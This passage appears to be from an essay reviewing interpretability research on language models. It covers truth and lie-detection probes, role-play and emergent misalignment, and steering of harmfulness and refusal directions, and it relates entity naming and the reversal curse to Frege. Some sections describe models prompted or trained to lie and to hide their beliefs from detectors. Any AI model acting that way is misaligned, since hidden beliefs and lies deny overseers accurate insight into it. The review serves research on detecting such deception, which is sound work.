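Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent for their probe, which was trained without labels, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. They also built a discordant case by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, so that a model imitating the prompt would keep giving wrong answers. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This is good evidence that the probe was not just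 detecting the answer the model was about to give. However, their argument for identifying what the probe found as truth was that few other features of a language model would be consistent in the same way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can reduce the loss to zero. If the feature *f* is 0 or 1 for each question, then setting p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f gives two probabilities that add up to 1, one of which is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

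The proof doesn't show that training would find such a feature, so they created discordant cases to test this. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance, and many predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead stated a random opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels still did well, so the models had not lost the information about the review.

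Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probe might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt, not what she believed. Their broader worry applies either way. A language model may well learn to represent what political groups, famous people or believers in a superstition think, because this helps it predict what they write. If those beliefs are coherent, they satisfy the same logical conditions as the truth, so adding more conditions of this kind may not help.

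Labels alone don't solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, following work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy for scientific facts in three late layers of the model.

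| Layer | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The further training included the ordinary versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy below 50 per cent is informative because it is worse than random guessing. The probe may partly respond to whether the words of a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a negation. This can't be the full explanation, because a probe that ignored negation completely would get only about 18 per cent right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training sets but not much beyond them.

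### Recent tests of truth probes

Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well across logical transformations and question answering, and that simple probes are enough when the model represents truth distinctly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth. It adds a third class for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. These statements help tell "false" apart from "not known to be true", which a probe with only two labels cannot distinguish.

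*Not One Belief* (2026) identifies the confidence a model expresses as another property that occurs together with truth. In a study by Kumaran, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the model assigned to its words did track correctness once they were calibrated. A probe for confidence could therefore look like a probe for truth on questions the model answers well, but fail on confident mistakes.

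Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) make the most careful separation of truth from what a character would say, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had language models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, the two sets differ only in the character's opinion of them.

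They trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. They also challenged the models by telling them that many experts disagreed, and asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training.

| Further training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
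|---|---|---|---|
| On the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| On the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| On narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow material such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave much more widely. Its probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows. Ordinary role-play, whether induced by instructions or by training on the character's answers, changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the probe's output. A direction that separated the two sets of false statements was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003).

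So the probe does not simply track what the character would say, but it may still track plausibility. False claims that the character would have believed scored 0.43 after the model was trained on the character's answers, which implies a score of about 0.38 before training. That earlier score is already more than a third of the way from false to true, though the model had not yet learned to play any character. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to coherence or likelihood, particularly for falsehoods that sound reasonable. Separating these from truth would require true statements that sound absurd, matched with false ones that sound equally absurd.

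*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead targets the model's *default belief*, which it defines as the stance that the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters check for this stance by asking each question five times. They then make the model play a character who contradicts it and test whether probes can still recover it. They discard every question on which the ordinary assistant is wrong, which makes sense for a study of lies but removes the questions that would separate default belief from truth. The two match on every remaining question, so a successful probe could be tracking either.

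Models trained to hide what they believe are harder still to obtain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Detectors based on activations or word probabilities had done better on more capable models when those models were prompted to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. A detector that used the written reasoning reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy, partly because the models had been selected for having readable beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

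### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so "harmful" and "refused" coincide in most examples. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal, and many took it to represent harmfulness as well. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three open models, using harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered.

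They read the activations at the last word or word-piece of the user's request and again at the end of the prompt, after the fixed formatting that follows every request. At each point, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which average the activations for the discordant requests resembled more.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
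|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

The activations are therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the first point and mainly by refusal at the second, though in some models the second pattern appeared only in later layers. Ordinary requests could not have shown this difference, because models refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so both groupings are the same. The harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. The activations at the first point still group these requests with other harmless ones, which is some evidence that the model is tracking more than vocabulary.

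Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each as the difference between two group averages. In one model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests averaged −0.14.

A low cosine similarity between two features is not enough to show that a network uses them separately. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two dictionary features as the product of their cosine similarity, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with a similarity of 0.5 that are never active together have an interaction of zero, while two with a similarity of 0.1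 that are active together on 40 per cent of inputs, with an average product of 5, have an interaction of 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.2. The harmfulness and refusal directions also come from different points in the prompt, which might account for some of the difference between them.

Steering gives causal evidence, but the obvious experiment could not separate harmfulness from refusal. When the researchers steered harmless requests along either direction, one of the models began to refuse them, in up to 94 per cent of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction. This result would be expected if the first direction makes the model treat a request as harmful and the second makes it refuse directly, but also if both directions do the same thing.

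They therefore changed the task so that the two explanations predicted different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering along a direction that represents harmfulness should change this answer to "Certainly", while steering along one that represents refusal should leave it at "No". The harmfulness direction did change the answer to "Certainly", and the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

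This is stronger evidence than the angle, because the two directions had opposite effects on the same inputs. The evidence supports the label "harmfulness" better than the label "refusal". Steering backwards along the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, so that direction may represent a negative reply in general. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a surface-level signal. The harmfulness direction also varied more across categories of risk than the refusal direction did. The model may represent several kinds of harm that people group under one word, and the single harmfulness direction may be their average.

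### What no input can separate

A single discordant case, such as a harmless request that a model refuses, shows that being harmful and being refused are different properties. The experiments then show which of them a given internal state follows. Failing to find a discordant case is weaker evidence that the properties are the same. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases include none, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of this size would contain no discordant cases.

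When two concepts refer to the same property, there are no cases where one applies and the other doesn't. If temperature and mean molecular energy are the same property in argon gas, a network will give the same answer for every accurate record, whichever concept it uses to represent the gas.

Two networks may still compute the same value in different ways, as when one computed *z* from pressure and volume and the other from the speeds of the atoms. Researchers can tell these two apart by giving both a record in which a faulty gauge gave the wrong pressure, which changes *z* only in the first. This test distinguishes the computations but not the properties, because the gas could not be in the state the record describes. Interchange interventions can also reveal the difference by showing which intermediate results each network depends on.

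Separate encoding is therefore not enough to show that a network represents two properties. The gas network encoded temperature twice, as two estimates. Harmfulness and refusal count as two properties because some requests have only one of them, whatever the angle between the directions that encode them. Knowing the route does not always settle which property a state represents either, as Sober's example of the triangle detector illustrates. But knowing the route can show that two networks, or two parts of one network, present the same property in different ways, if there are independent grounds for thinking the property is the same.

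## One referent under several names in language models

Without looking inside a model, people can often establish that two proper names refer to the same thing. For example, the French DJ David Guetta has also released records as Jack Back. Researchers can therefore give a language model two such names and test whether it treats them as referring to the same thing.

### Signs of shared reference

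A model's internal states could *converge*, so that its activations for "Jack Back" are closer to those for "David Guetta" than to those for another musician's name. Facts could *transfer*, so that the model can use what it learned about "David Guetta" in training when a question uses "Jack Back". The model could also *draw inferences across* the names. Given "Jack Back is playing in Oslo tonight" and "David Guetta is French", it could conclude that a Frenchman is playing in Oslo tonight.

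Each of these can occur without the others. A model that stored every fact twice, once under each name, would answer questions correctly under both names even if its states for them had nothing in common. The states could also be similar only because both names belong to DJs.

Treating the names as interchangeable everywhere would be a mistake too. Suppose Ana knows that David Guetta is a DJ but thinks Jack Back is a footballer. She is in the position of Frege's astronomer, and a model that reports on her has to keep the names apart:

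| How the model treats the names | "Is Jack Back a DJ?" | "Would Ana say that Jack Back is a DJ?" |
|---|---|---|
| As unrelated | A guess | No |
| As interchangeable | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| As two names of one man | Yes | No |

The second question is about what Ana would say, because philosophers disagree about what she believes. Nathan Salmon has argued that she does believe that Jack Back is a DJ, since she believes it of the man, and that saying so only sounds false because she wouldn't put it that way.

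A model can meet both demands if its activations for the two names are partly the same. In the simplest case, the activations would be r + n₁ and r + n₂, where r represents the man and n₁ and n₂ represent the names. Later layers could use r to look up facts about him, and n₁ and n₂ to predict what Ana would say. Partial convergence is therefore better than complete convergence, which would leave nothing at that point in the network to distinguish the names.

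### Do mentions of one thing cluster?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured convergence in five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used about 160,000 sentences that mention people, places, teams and other things, with each mention labeled by what it refers to. They gave each model every sentence twice in a row and recorded the activations at the last word-piece of the mention in the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence.

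They then checked whether the mentions of each thing formed a cluster of their own. Suppose there are 50 mentions of Joe Biden, and the cluster around their average contains 40 mentions, 32 of which refer to Biden. The cluster's *purity* is 32/40 = 0.80, its *inverse purity* is 32/50 = 0.64, and its F1 score is 0.71.

The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 across all levels of difficulty on names that can refer to several things, such as "Georgia" for the country and the US state, and 0.66 to 0.8 on things with several names. The ranges are not directly comparable because the researchers grouped the data differently, but both were well above the scores of word vectors that ignore context.

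Pairs of names that look different were harder. Sakata and colleagues measured the difference as the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. "Obama" becomes "Barack Obama" with seven insertions, so the difference is 7/12, or 0.58. Scores fell noticeably when the difference exceeded 0.8. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, the F1 score in one Llama 2 model was only 0.5.

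These scores warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers first reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Like a probe's score, the result therefore shows only that the activations contain the information needed to group the mentions. The clusters may also partly reflect subject matter, since sentences about either Taugrés or Saski Baskonia are about Spanish basketball and the activations come from a model that has processed the whole sentence.

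Sakata and colleagues also looked for effects on the output by having a Llama 2 model complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" with each of an organisation's names. When the names were similar, on average 71 per cent of them led to the most common answer for that organisation, compared with 39 per cent when the names were very different. This fits the idea that poor clustering causes inconsistent answers, but names that look alike may also produce the same answer simply because they share word-pieces. In another test, how well a thing's mentions clustered correlated only weakly (about 0.18) with how accurately the model could tell it from something else.

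A picture and a name can also activate the same feature. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026), a set of workshop slides, gives the example of a dictionary feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active on descriptions of the bridge in English and other languages, and on photographs of it.

### The same question under another name

Convergence matters most if it lets a model use what it has learned under one name when it encounters another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether facts transfer in this way. Its dataset, RedirectQA, is built from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Each question has at least two versions that differ only in the subject's name. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of an article's title and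 another name for its subject.

They had tried the idea on an earlier set of questions with Pythia-12B, an open model whose training text is public. In 23.7 per cent of pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. Some of its errors on RedirectQA were:

| Question | Answer under the article's title | Answer under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation of David Guetta / Jack Back | DJ | Actor (wrong) |
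| Sport of José García Castro / Pepillo II | Baseball (wrong) | Soccer |
| Occupation of Stan Coveleski / Stan Covaleski | Baseball player | Actor (wrong) |

All 13 models that Nishida and colleagues tested gave inconsistent answers to some pairs. Changes to punctuation, accents or capital letters reduced consistency slightly, while pseudonyms and initials reduced it much more. Larger models tended to be more consistent. The models tested were the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini and others with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may overstate the problem for the strongest models of 2026.

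By Frege's test, an inconsistent pair is evidence of two concepts, but it doesn't show that the two names refer to different things for the model. People who have never heard that Jack Back is David Guetta also can't say what Jack Back does for a living, yet on a causal theory of reference they still refer to Guetta when they use the name. The measure also counts a pair as consistent if both answers are wrong, even if the answers differ.

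To see whether models store facts separately for each name, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name, and each person or thing under any name, occurred in the training text of the models where this was possible. If storage were completely separate, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities go together after removing what a third one explains. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlations with accuracy were:

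| Name in the question | Frequency of the thing, given that of the name | Frequency of the name, given that of the thing |
|---|---|---|
| The article's title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

Text that uses a person's other names seems to improve accuracy, which is evidence against completely separate storage for each name. But the correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy, and better-known people may also be easier to guess about.

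Patients say "Advil" or "Tylenol" where a textbook uses the generic name. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, had physicians match brand names with generic ones and swapped them in two sets of medical exam questions. The models' performance fell by 1 to 10 per cent. Some of this fall may have occurred because the models had memorised the original wording from their training data, and that part would be weak evidence of what the names mean to the models. Also, "Advil" names a product and "ibuprofen" its active ingredient, so the correct answer to a question about price or packaging could depend on which name is used.

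### One fact in seventeen languages

"France" and its Japanese equivalent are also two names for one thing, and researchers can check whether a model can match them by asking it to translate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They measured a model's consistency between two languages as the share of facts it got right in both, among those it got right in at least one. They also had the models translate the names in each fact. Across the 136 language pairs, consistency correlated at more than 0.7 with how well a model translated the subjects' names.

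Translation was much easier than recall for Gemma 12B, Google's open model. At least one of four translations (the subject's name and the answer's, each in both directions) succeeded for nearly every fact, but the model answered correctly in both languages only 64 per cent of the time. Some of this gap comes from facts it got wrong in both languages. Its average accuracy was 73 per cent, so it answered about 82 per cent of facts correctly in at least one language (73 + 73 − 64). About 18 per cent were therefore right in only one language, and 18 per cent in neither.

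Liu and colleagues conclude that matching names is nearly a prerequisite for consistent answers. They note that in the more multilingual models, over 99 per cent of consistent facts had matched names. This is weak evidence for Gemma 12B, because nearly all its inconsistent facts had matched names too. Stronger evidence is that models were consistent on fewer than 10 per cent of the facts whose names they couldn't match. Obscurity could also explain this result, since the names of obscure things may be hard to translate and the models may never have learned the facts about them.

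Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. When the researchers added the English name in brackets after the original one, consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.55 in the largest OLMo model, which learned mainly from English text, and from 0.78 to 0.83 in Gemma 12B. The addition gives the model no fact about France except its English name, so the model must already have had some of the knowledge but failed to retrieve it when given only the original name.

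### From "A is B" to "B is A"

The simplest inference between two names is to reverse an identity, as in concluding from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" that Phosphorus is Hesperus. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often fail at this when they have learned the identity in training. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the team trained existing models further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description fitted only one person, so it referred to the same individual as the name. The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. When prompted with the second half of a sentence, a model was no more likely to produce the first half than random words.

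Not every sentence of the form "A is B" states an identity. *Venus is bright* cannot be reversed, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) includes the caveat that "B is A" may not be a valid inverse. Many reversal tests use relations between two different things, such as one animal being more dangerous than another. Failures on those tests are failures of logic or memory, and only tests like the celebrity test provide evidence about shared reference.

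*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that the reversal curse occurs because a model represents the same thing in its lower layers when reading about it and in its upper layers when about to name it, and nothing in training pushes the model to connect the two representations. People, by contrast, connect both "the city that held the 2024 Olympics" and "the centre of the French Revolution" with Paris.

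Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because many facts are too rare to appear in both orders. Their remedy was to train on reversed text as well, leaving names intact. Changing the training objective also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a task where Llama scored zero.

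In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that ordinary next-word training gives almost no correct reversals. When Gemma also had to fill in hidden words during training, it named the right celebrity in 45 per cent of cases, and BERT, an older model, did so in 86.4 per cent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the names, so the models never had to supply a name from a description during training.

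They then tested whether these models had learned a single representation of each fact for both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact (for Gemma, an unrelated one). The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored each fact as two entries. If so, answering correctly in both directions is not evidence of a shared representation. Their measurement may exaggerate the separation, though, because they took the activations just before the model produces the missing word, which differs between the two directions. They acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a non-linear link.

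These failures concern what a model learns from training. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information in the prompt much more flexibly, so a model that can't reverse an identity from its training data may easily reverse one stated in the prompt.

### Where an object is and what a question asks about it

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses scenes of coloured shapes to separate what a model represents about an object from how a question describes it. In the question "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?", the blue square is the *target*, the object to be located, and the green triangle is the *reference*, the object whose position it is compared with. Three models that accept images (LLaVA, InternVL and Pixtral) received the scenes either as pictures or as text, and the language models they were built from received the text.

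Each case has two altered versions. In a *location swap*, the two objects trade places and the question stays the same. In a *role reversal*, the scene stays the same, but the question instead asks where the green triangle is relative to the blue square. Both changes reverse the correct answer.

Models that answered single questions well did less well on pairs. On photographs of real objects, LLaVA answered 88.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but got both questions of a pair right in 81.0 per cent of role reversals and 78.3 per cent of location swaps. If its errors were independent and equally common in both versions, it would get about 79 per cent of pairs right (0.889²), so the gap doesn't indicate any special difficulty with pairs. Two of the language models almost always answered "left" or "above", so they scored 50 per cent on single questions and zero on pairs.

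The experiment on the models' activations went as follows:

1. The researchers copied activations from a run with one correct answer into a run with the opposite one. After a location swap, this restored the first answer when they copied the activations for the scene in early layers, those for the objects' names in the question in middle layers, or those at the end of the prompt in late layers. After a role reversal, copying the activations for the scene did nothing, as expected, since the scene was the same.
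2. To isolate location, they took the activations at each object's name, subtracted the average for that kind of object, and averaged what remained over all objects in the same place.
3. They changed the location in the activations at the objects' names, leaving the scene and question alone, and checked whether the answer changed to match.
4. To isolate role, they subtracted the activations for an object as the reference from those for the same object as the target. They averaged over questions that mentioned the target first and questions that mentioned it second, so that word order could not explain the difference.
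5. They pushed activations along the resulting direction, or against it, and measured the effect on the answers.

An invented example with two activations shows how the second step works:

| | On the left | On the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red circle" | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 2) |
| "blue square" | (2, 6) | (2, 8) | (2, 7) |

Subtracting each row's average leaves (0, −1) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right" for every object. Adding the difference, (0, 2), to the activations for a red circle on the left gives (5, 3), the activations for a red circle on the right.

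Changing the location in this way reversed the three models' answers in up to 75.0, 93.8 and 87.5 per cent of cases with pictures, and up to 53.6, 87.0 and 82.3 per cent with text. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects. Pushing against the role direction made the correct answer less likely, and pushing along it improved performance on photographs, even though the researchers had found the direction using drawings. When Pixtral read descriptions of the photographs, the share of role reversals for which it got both answers right rose from 57.8 to 65.7 per cent.

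### Is this Frege's distinction?

In his slides, Paperno interprets the results in Frege's terms, though the article on the experiment does not. He compares location to reference, because it changes when the world changes and stays the same when the roles change. He compares role to a component of sense, because it changes with the description and stays the same when the world changes. Researchers can read and steer location and role separately, and he takes this as an experimental test of Frege's claim that sense and reference are separable.

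The experiment shows that researchers can separately manipulate the models' representations of a fact about the scene and a fact about the question. Any account of sense and reference in a model would need something like that. But the experiment doesn't give the model one object under two names, since the blue square is always called "the blue square".

Role reversal also differs from the change Frege had in mind. Replacing "the morning star" with "the evening star" in "The morning star circles the Sun" leaves the sentence true, as Paperno's slides point out. Reversing the roles changes the correct answer from "left" to "right", because the question is about a different object. A closer parallel would be the pair "The red circle is to the left of the blue square" and "The blue square is to the right of the red circle". These sentences exchange the roles but describe the same arrangement,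 so a model should treat both as true or both as false.

Location isn't clearly a matter of reference either. It is a property of the square, as Paperno's diagram shows, and a property can serve as a mode of presentation, as location does in "the shape on the left". For Frege, sense determines reference, but role doesn't pick out anything by itself, since any object can be the target of a question.

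Paperno lists as an open question whether models separate sense from reference and whether one comes before the other, and he proposes an experiment that comes closer to Frege's case. The model must refer to the same red circle each time while only a third object in the scene changes. If there is no other circle, "the circle" is enough, but if the third object is a blue circle, the model needs "the red circle". Researchers would look for the layers at which the model's activations show which object it will refer to and which description it will use. If the object came first, the model would be choosing a description for an object it had already picked out. The two could also emerge together, or the model could settle on a likely phrase and refer to whatever fits it.

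### Numbers, units and temperatures

None of these studies gives a model two expressions for one quantity, but the same signs of shared reference apply to "12", "twelve" and "XII", or to "50 °F" and "10 °C". Connecting the name "Jack Back" to David Guetta requires knowing a fact about the world, but converting 50 °F to 10 °C only requires subtracting 32 and dividing by 1.8. If a model has learned this rule and still fails to connect the two temperatures, a missing fact about the world can't explain the failure.

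A good test needs cases in which the written numbers and the temperatures are ordered differently. For example, water at 50 °F is colder than water at 20 °C. Suppose researchers find a direction that gives the temperature in sentences that use Celsius, and then apply it to "The water is at 50 °F". They should read 10 if the direction encodes temperature and 50 if it encodes the written number. To test whether the model uses the direction, they could do an interchange intervention, copying the value along it from the Fahrenheit sentence into "The water is at 20 °C" and asking the model whether the water is colder than 15 °C. The answer should change from "no" to "yes" if the value represents temperature and stay "no" if it represents the written number.

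Success would show that the model connects two scales for one magnitude, but not that it connects temperature with mean molecular energy, because no conversion rule relates those two in every material. For argon, a model should infer that the mean energy of the atoms doubles between 300 and 600 kelvin but rises by only about 7 per cent between 20 and 40 °C (293 and 313 kelvin). If a student can read a thermometer but has never heard of molecules, the model should report that she thinks the argon is at 300 kelvin without attributing to her any belief about the energy of its atoms.
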